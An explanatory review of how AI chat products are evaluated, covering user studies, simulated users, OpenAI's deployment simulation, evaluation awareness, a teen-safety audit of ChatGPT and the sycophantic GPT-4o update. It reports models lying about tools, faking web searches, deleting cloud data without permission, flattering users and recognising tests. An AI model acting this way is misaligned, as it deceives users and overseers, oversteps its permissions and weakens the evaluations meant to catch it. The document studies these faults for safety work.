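*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar but milder problem outside medicine. Participants answered 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Model accuracy on the usual test, which requires a single-letter reply, differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely cut the gap to 10 points and required almost no extra resources.

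Testing the two models without users also greatly overstated the gap between them. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them, partly because people caught some of Llama's mistakes.

Format matters for newer models too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on 17 medical scenarios, some written as structured records and some in a patient's own style. How often a model appeared to underrate an emergency depended partly on how the researchers asked.

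### Whether people follow the advice

Bean's participants were pretending to be ill, so ignoring a model's advice could not harm them. People with real problems seem to follow advice more often. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked about their own lives, including their health and careers. Of those who did so with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the group's well-being did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the share who followed the advice at 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

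Self-reports probably overstate how much people did, and some would have done the same without GPT-4o. But if the true figure is even half of the reported 60%, there is a good chance that a user will act on bad advice about a serious matter. The two studies also measured different things, since choosing a diagnosis from a list is harder than following a suggestion to ring your sister. A developer therefore can't apply the uptake rate for one kind of advice to another.

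### The same advice for different people

The consequences of advice also depend on who takes it. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, a language model used as a judge lowered its safety rating for the same answers from about 5 out of 7 to 3 once it had information that the user was highly vulnerable. The study used 48 questions on health and money, such as how to lose weight without a gym, and nine user profiles for each of eight themes.

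One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer she gets includes advice to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat a bit less. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but such tracking could trigger a relapse in her. The answer mentions eating disorders only in its last line, after the instructions.

Another case is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and Kempermann and colleagues object to the answer's advice to put it in a savings account, where it earns less than the debt costs. But the account is only meant to hold the money while he decides, and the next step is to pay off any debt charging more than about 7 or 8%. He might well get lost among the treasury bills and retirement accounts before he reaches that step, but a judge that rates text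 can't determine whether he would.

Real users might say more about themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. The table shows ratings for highly vulnerable clients and the gap that remained after adding five facts.

| Subject and model | Rating without profile | Rating with profile | Gap after adding five facts |
|---|---|---|---|
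| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 3.22 | 0.75 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 2.86 | 0.89 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 3.04 | 0.71 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 3.03 | 1.32 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 2.82 | 1.44 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 2.88 | 1.32 |

Adding five facts more than halved the gap in finance and cut it by over a third in health, but did not close it. It made no significant difference whether the researchers added the facts that professionals thought most relevant or the ones that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

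The judge's instructions may have produced part of the gap. They allowed it to rate an answer one point lower for a highly vulnerable user and one point higher for a user with strong resources. The version without a profile had no such rule. The remaining gap in finance is smaller than this one-point adjustment. The example of the girl with anorexia still shows that the same words can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another, but how much the risk differs on average remains unknown.

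### Designing a test around the person

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that some harms can only be measured in people. They give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a safety test, but the student's judgement and emotional dependence slowly change.

Under the proposal, the tester first identifies the harm and who suffers it, whether the user or someone else. The tester then describes the context, including what the user wants and how they work with the model. Someone who hands over a whole task will notice different mistakes from someone chatting idly. Next, the tester chooses what to measure in people, such as a belief, a mood, a decision or how often they follow the model's suggestions. The tester also decides whether to use live participants,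 existing chat logs or simulated users.

For a voice app, the harm might be that someone with a head injury doesn't get medical help. Participants would receive a story in which they have quarrelled with a flatmate, bumped their head and take blood thinners, and would ask the chatbot about the quarrel. Afterwards they would choose what to do next on Bean's five-step scale, with doctors having agreed on the right answer beforehand. The tester would randomly assign them to four groups:

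- typing to the text app and reading its replies
- typing to the text app and hearing its replies read aloud
- speaking to the voice app
- using no chatbot

Readers and listeners both type their messages and get replies from the same system, so a difference in their choices would mostly come from listening. This isolates h at least for the first reply, after which the conversations may diverge. If listeners do as well as readers but the voice app's users do worse, the likely causes are the app's shorter replies or what people leave out when they speak. Comparing these groups with the one that has no chatbot shows whether any version is better than no advice.

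Suppose 70% of readers choose to get help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60%, the tester needs about 360 people in each of four groups, or 1,440 in all. Paying each participant £2.25, as Bean and colleagues did, would cost £3,240, a small sum for a company that trains large models. The tester should also grade every reply in the usual way. If the grades predict what people choose, later versions can rely more on them, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend.

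### Risk, time and pay

People given a made-up injury are in no danger, but they also don't feel the fear and urgency that a real one would cause. Testers can't study emotional dependence as safely, because to find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent, they have to risk making some of them dependent.

Careful procedures reduce the risk to participants. Before their five-day trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They rewrote its instructions for every group before the main trial. An ethics board reviewed the study, and participants got a full explanation afterwards and could have their data deleted. However, because the researchers had changed the instructions, they learned less from the trial about what an uncorrected model would do. A company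 that releases a chatbot without such a trial still exposes people to the chatbot, in far larger numbers and without debriefing them.

Short trials can produce misleading results. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood more than cold ones did, but this benefit faded with repeated use, and there was no lasting improvement in well-being. A one-day test would have favoured the relationship-seeking chatbots. Even the four-week voice trial may have been too brief for dependence to develop.

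Longer studies cost more and lose more participants. Akbulut and colleagues paid 992 participants $20 an hour for five sessions averaging 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus, which comes to about $47,000, not counting the intake survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed real users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey, although it paid $10, up from $4. If the people who dropped out were doing unusually badly or unusually well, the results are biased by an unknown amount.

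Paid volunteers may also not try very hard, so Chang and colleagues offered theirs ten cents for each correct answer. Low effort could explain why everyone's scores were low in Bean's study, but it can't easily explain why participants with a model did worse at naming conditions than the control group, who were paid the same.

### Replacing people with simulated users

Simulated users need no consent forms and cost less than human participants. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and models, and reported that their simulated alternative cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. However, simulated users may share the weaknesses of the system they test. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 ran a tool for sorting emergency patients, the simulated patients it questioned and the judge that scored it. If GPT-5.2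 tends to overlook a symptom, all three may overlook it. The researchers also had people rate the tool's output on 40 cases.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison so far of human and simulated users in customer service. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and 31 models played the same customers. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

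The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which were wordier, politer and quicker to give every detail. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. More capable models weren't reliably better at acting like people, and neither were four models that developers had trained for such roles. When the researchers described the differences in a prompt and told a model to behave accordingly, its overall score fell.

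An agent can also work better for some users than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers also matched the African American Vernacular English speakers less closely, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

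The same study reports that simulated users underrate agents on the hardest tasks, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time. This finding is weaker because the researchers defined the hardest tasks as those that simulated users had failed all five times. Some of those failures were bad luck, so almost any new group would have done better.

More favourable evidence comes from simulators that copy particular people. When Dou and colleagues gave profiles of real users' knowledge and writing habits to GPT-4o, the correlation between its ratings of AI assistants and people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their human conversations, and its correlation with people's accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real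 and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing and found a large gap, but combining simulators with different habits reduced it.

All of these improvements needed data from real people. A developer with recorded conversations already has such data, but not for a surface it hasn't launched. Most of the tasks also involved a user who wants something definite, such as a refund or a finished essay. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to medical or social conversations, where Bean's simulated patients did badly.

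Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare systems broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For the voice app, simulated callers could try hundreds of injuries to find the ones where callers don't get the advice. The 1,440 participants could then work through the worst of those, including versions where the caller is curt or confused, or forgets to mention the blood thinners.

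## Forecasting behaviour from recorded conversations

Simulated users are poor substitutes for people partly because a model has to invent what they say. A developer with a popular product can instead test a new model on millions of messages from real people. The best reply to the claim that pre-release tests can't forecast harm is that the tests may fail only because their inputs are wrong, in which case inputs from real use would fix them. OpenAI takes this approach in its deployment simulation and has published the method's failures as well as its successes.

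### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT while people there are still using GPT-5.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
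2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in software that imitates ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the launch, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the rates.

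For example, a man might send 20 messages about his insomnia to GPT-5.2 and then write that he can't see the point of any of it. GPT-5.4 receives the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's replies, and adds one reply.

In the notation of the formula for expected harm, the forecast rate of a behaviour c is

r_c = Σ_x p_old(x) q_new(c|x)

Here p_old(x) is how often conversation x occurred with the old model, and q_new(c|x) is the chance that the new model responds to it with behaviour c. Unlike an ordinary safety test, deployment simulation weights each input by how often people send it, so the result is a frequency that OpenAI can check. This frequency does not include h, the harm that results from the behaviour.

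OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Its system card for GPT-5.5 reports estimates from recent user traffic alongside scores on hard prompts.

### Forecasts for four ChatGPT models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing hateful content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about tools. GPT-5 graded the replies.

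They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The other assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

The simplest forecast to make before a launch is whether a problem will become more or less common. The hard-prompt tests cover nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over three launches. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the hard-prompt tests did so in seven (54%).

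That gap somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard-prompt tests' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed the test, so it predicted no change. In the other ten comparisons, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. Also, nobody knows before a launch which rates will change a lot, and over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate changed little, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16. Still, the misses on extremism are a fair criticism of the hard-prompt test, because a test that every model passes can't forecast changes.

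The individual rates for GPT-5.4 show how much the quality of the forecasts varied.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
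| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. The simulation also predicted that the model would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often, but it did so two and a half times as often. That error is much smaller, but emotional reliance is more likely to hurt someone than calculator hacking is.

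The simulation was more accurate than the forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where the forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor.

The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and launch. A forecast of no change can also correlate highly with real rates, because common faults tend to stay common and rare ones rare. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation with real use is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast of no change.

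The case for the simulation is that a forecast of no change can never give a warning. It would have missed the tripling in lies about tools, and it can't reveal a fault that didn't exist before. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that launch. But they ran the audit after the launch, and this is their only example.

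OpenAI registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the launch. It then improved its software and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set did not beat the hard-prompt forecasts by more than chance could explain (p = 0.13). The revised set did (p = 0.006), but its advantage became borderline (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected errors in the comparison data. For these reasons, they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

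### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a third simulation after the launch, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / third simulation) × (third simulation / forecast)

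The first ratio compares the same model on the same conversations in different surroundings, so it measures a response difference. The second changes only the conversations, so it measures an input difference.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated product and the real one. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so these differences must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

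OpenAI had access to its own model and product and still got a rate badly wrong because its imitation was imperfect. This supports the claim that a model's surroundings have a large effect on its behaviour. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a software mismatch, since fixed, in which the simulation generated replies through different software from ChatGPT's. If they are right, the error came mainly from a technical difference rather than a deliberate layer such as the system prompt. An outside tester with only API access is less likely to notice such a mismatch.

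The forecast of no change avoids this problem because its rates come from the real product. A developer could combine the two approaches by correcting the simulation's forecast for its error on an earlier model. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion would have changed it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. This correction works only if the proportional error is stable from one model to the next.

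Changes in the conversations mattered less, but the test was an easy one because people were typing to ChatGPT both before and after each launch, a few months apart, and many were presumably the same people. The result doesn't show that conversations would change as little if the same people started talking to a voice app.

Even a good forecast can go out of date. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts during that time, and people's habits may have shifted too, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

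### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Using real conversations may also help with the problem of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it infers that nothing real is at stake. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

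Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness that it was being tested. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

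| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The separate copy flagged 5.1% of simulated conversations as possible tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This seems to be because its reasoning mostly referred to obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", which people rarely include in ordinary chats. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

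A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones, even when the models don't comment on it. This difference could reflect an exam-like format rather than an understanding of what a test is, but counting remarks about testing in the chain of thought probably still underestimates awareness.

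Newer models recognise tests more reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge how test-like each of 746 transcripts was. Given one test and one real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test higher about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

### Agents that use tools

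Simulating a chat is fairly easy because the model only has to write a reply. An agent is harder to simulate because it may edit files or send messages, and what it does next depends on the result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could see the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge then tried to tell each real transcript from its simulated counterpart. Without these aids, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. But GPT-5.4 served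 as both imitator and judge, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model would notice.

Simulations have been less convincing since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, in which the judge mistook the simulation for the real transcript 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so Astra, rather than the simulation, may explain part of the gap. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed awareness in 2.8% of the same tasks. Both models' rates in the simulation are far below the 41% to 51% that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in its tests of Astra.

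Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol after OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had shown awareness, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement.

Models may also be more likely to recognise a test in situations where they often misbehave, so a low average rate of awareness is less reassuring than it looks. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour too.

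### A public substitute for private conversations

OpenAI also tested whether outside researchers, who can't get ChatGPT's logs, could use the public WildChat collection instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They can show roughly which faults are common, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two models.

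Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 also used its browser as a calculator about as often when given WildChat conversations as it did in real use, although those conversations predate the behaviour. Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six faults most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Their errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, which is unsurprising because WildChat consists largely of short chats.

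Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding it from the grader raised the average error on such faults from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. A larger obstacle is that outsiders would have only the API, whereas OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through its own safety software, as it does for real users. These results are therefore probably the best an outsider could hope for.

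Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies through their APIs, with an OpenAI model judging the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these eleven in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.97), which suggests that invented tests have some value. However, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may mostly detect common faults such as making things up. Their ranking also came from APIs, and Wang and colleagues found that API rankings carry over only partly to chat products.

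### What recorded conversations leave out

OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. Someone who wants to discuss a drinking problem may well choose a temporary chat, and someone worried about a rash may attach a photograph, so the forecasts are probably least reliable for some of the most sensitive conversations.

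The simulation also stops after one reply. If GPT-5.2 has spent 20 turns encouraging a delusion, GPT-5.4 has to respond to a situation it might never have created. Conversely, a careful old model can leave the new one few chances to go wrong. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

The people in recorded conversations can't react to the new model. They can't discover that it is warmer than the last one and start confiding in it, or that it will do something the last one refused. A simulation based on posts to Grok from the autumn of 2025 would have contained few requests to undress people in photographs, and would have given no sign that users were about to copy such requests by the million.

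That case also complicates an argument for giving ordinary traffic more weight than hard prompts. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the change, arguing that a few hateful replies to determined users matter little if such replies are rare in practice. This reasoning is sound for a private chat but less so for a public feed, where users copy the requests that worked.

A sample of conversations can be too small to include rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain no examples about 37% of the time. A fault that occurs once in ten million messages would almost certainly not appear in a sample of that size, yet a product that handles a billion messages would produce it about 100 times. Testers can look for such faults by sampling more heavily from conversations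 where they seem likely, then adjusting the estimated rates to account for this. They can also write hard prompts, which OpenAI continues to use for this reason.

### Using one surface's conversations for another

A surface that doesn't exist yet has no conversations to sample. The developer could borrow some from a similar product, but results so far suggest that forecasts get worse as the borrowed conversations differ more from the real ones. When conversations changed between successive models in ChatGPT, the change caused only modest forecasting errors. Older typed chats from another site gave somewhat worse forecasts overall and were nearly useless for forecasting faults that depend on tools. OpenAI also warns that its staff's coding tasks don't directly measure safety among outside customers. Nobody has published a similar test of using typed conversations to forecast behaviour in a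 voice app.

Conversations borrowed from another company's product pose a further problem because the earlier replies come from that company's model. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in borrowed conversations, but traces of the original model remained. Conversations that began with Claude still looked more like real use than ones that began with GPT or Gemini, whichever model was the judge. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

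A developer can correct for some differences between surfaces by reweighting recorded conversations to match the mix of topics expected on the new surface. Suppose a fault occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies about personal matters and 10 of every 100,000 about work (these figures are invented). If 35% of typed conversations are personal, the overall rate is 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 10 = 20.5 per 100,000 replies. If the developer expects 70% of voice conversations to be personal, the forecast for voice is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 per 100,000. The developer needs a good estimate of the personal share of voice conversations, which might come from a competitor's published figures or a small first launch.

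The behaviour of a new bot for a social feed may be easier to forecast than that of a voice app, because researchers have already collected large numbers of public threads in which people call on Grok. A company could cut off each thread right after the request to Grok and have its own bot reply, using the instructions it will have at release. The company would need to account for the fact that those users had already learned what Grok would and wouldn't do.

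When a chatbot is a contact in a messaging app, the earlier messages in a conversation depend heavily on the chatbot's character. People asked Big sis Billie whether she was real after she had flirted with them, and they might never have asked a plainer bot. Developers can use simulated users to replace missing conversations, as the bank Nubank does for its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this as useful for guiding development rather than for reproducing real use exactly.

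Reweighting recorded conversations can't add messages that nobody has typed. A developer could have people read every typed report of a head injury aloud and play the recordings to the voice app. That would test how the app responds to speech, including its transcription errors and short replies. But the spoken reports would be as complete as the typed ones, so the test would miss cases such as a man on a crowded train who mentions only the bump on his head.

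## Testing the finished product before and after launch

By replaying old conversations, testers can forecast what a new model will write to a distressed teenager, but not whether the product will then warn the teenager's parents. The warning depends on software that scans the conversation, finds the linked parent account and sends an email or text. A test through the API leaves out this software, along with age checks, break reminders and memory controls, so testers can only check these safeguards in the finished product.

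### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August. It promised break reminders, a study mode that guides pupils through homework, and parental alerts about eating disorders as well as the existing ones about suicide and self-harm. The product is a set of settings, instructions, filters and screens that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers, and it has no model of its own.

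Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in the month before the launch so it could send the same prompts again afterwards. *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by the charity's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline. Testers then recorded what each reply offered.

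| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, but the drop in hotlines probably isn't. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. Replies were also about half as long after the launch. Before it, nearly all replies contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards.

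The institute acknowledges that the new teenage settings may not have caused these drops, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. A parent can decide whether to allow ChatGPT without knowing the cause, but OpenAI needs to know it to fix the problem. The testers also left out voice mode and didn't measure how consistently they scored the replies.

Some of the faults the testers found would never appear in an API test. In a conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked for a star rating. A teenager could get around Quiet Hours, the period when a parent has blocked the app, by changing the time zone on their phone.

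### The missing alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. One persona repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life. None of the conversations produced an alert.

The institute's broader tests produced four parent alerts. Two arrived before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the later two in its headline, but the ratio of alerts to prompts is a poor measure of the system. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, and parents don't need a separate alert for each one.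 The absence of any alerts from the new accounts is more worrying.

OpenAI objects that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. It checks a parent's identity before linking two accounts, which can take several hours, and it told the institute that alerts take about three hours. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but gave no number. If there were seven such accounts, for example, seven conversations without an alert would still be consistent with a system that sends one in up to about a third of similar cases. That would be a poor rate for explicit requests for a suicide plan, but well above zero.

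Even if OpenAI is right, the test revealed a period of several hours when a parent could believe that the alerts were working before they were. OpenAI added a mention of the delay to a help page only after the institute's tests. Each family goes through this period only once, so it may add little to the total harm, but some parents will link the accounts on the same evening they become frightened for their child.

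The institute's own dates give some reason to doubt its conclusion that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. The first alert after the launch came on 28 August, three days after the second round of tests began. The second came on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched on alerts about eating disorders. Accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time, so the delay in linking could explain much of the pattern. OpenAI could largely settle the question by checking its records for the test accounts, without looking at any real teenager's messages.

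Another part of the test probably ended too soon. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning middle-school homework and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version. According to Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI responded that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test therefore shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version, but not that age prediction never works.

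OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data show that users under 18 received more hotline resources during the same period. Both findings could be true. The institute sent the same prompts in both rounds, so it measured how ChatGPT's replies changed. OpenAI's figure also depends on how many teenagers wrote about a crisis, and that number may have risen when schools reopened.

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. OpenAI also saw a draft of the assessment and could suggest factual corrections. Common Sense Media still gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

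### Staged launches and A/B tests

OpenAI was collecting data for its own tests when ChatGPT showed a tester in crisis two replies to choose between. Developers can test a new version on their users in two main ways. In a staged launch, they give it to a small share of users and extend it to more if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare the two groups.

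These tests are far more realistic than any laboratory test because real people send real messages and may act on the answers. All three factors in the formula for expected harm therefore have their true values. Random assignment also prevents differences between the people who choose each product from distorting the comparison.

A test on real users can harm them. If a new version doubled the rate of some serious harm from 10 to 20 per million conversations (invented figures), the developer would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The new version would harm about 24 extra people in the process. OpenAI could collect enough ChatGPT conversations within a day, but it would also have to recognise the harm in its data, and someone who follows bad advice and ends up in hospital may not return to the chat to report it.

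### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in an A/B test, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, the company ran automated tests on stored prompts, asked expert testers to spend time with the model, ran safety evaluations and gave the update to a small number of users.

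The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch tests specifically measured. The company decided to trust the users' reaction over the experts' doubts.

The update reached all users by 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

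The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people used ChatGPT. OpenAI had also used the thumbs ratings to train the update. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test that counts approval, even if its advice is bad. The test had excellent ecological validity but poor construct validity, because users' approval is a bad measure of whether a reply serves their interests.

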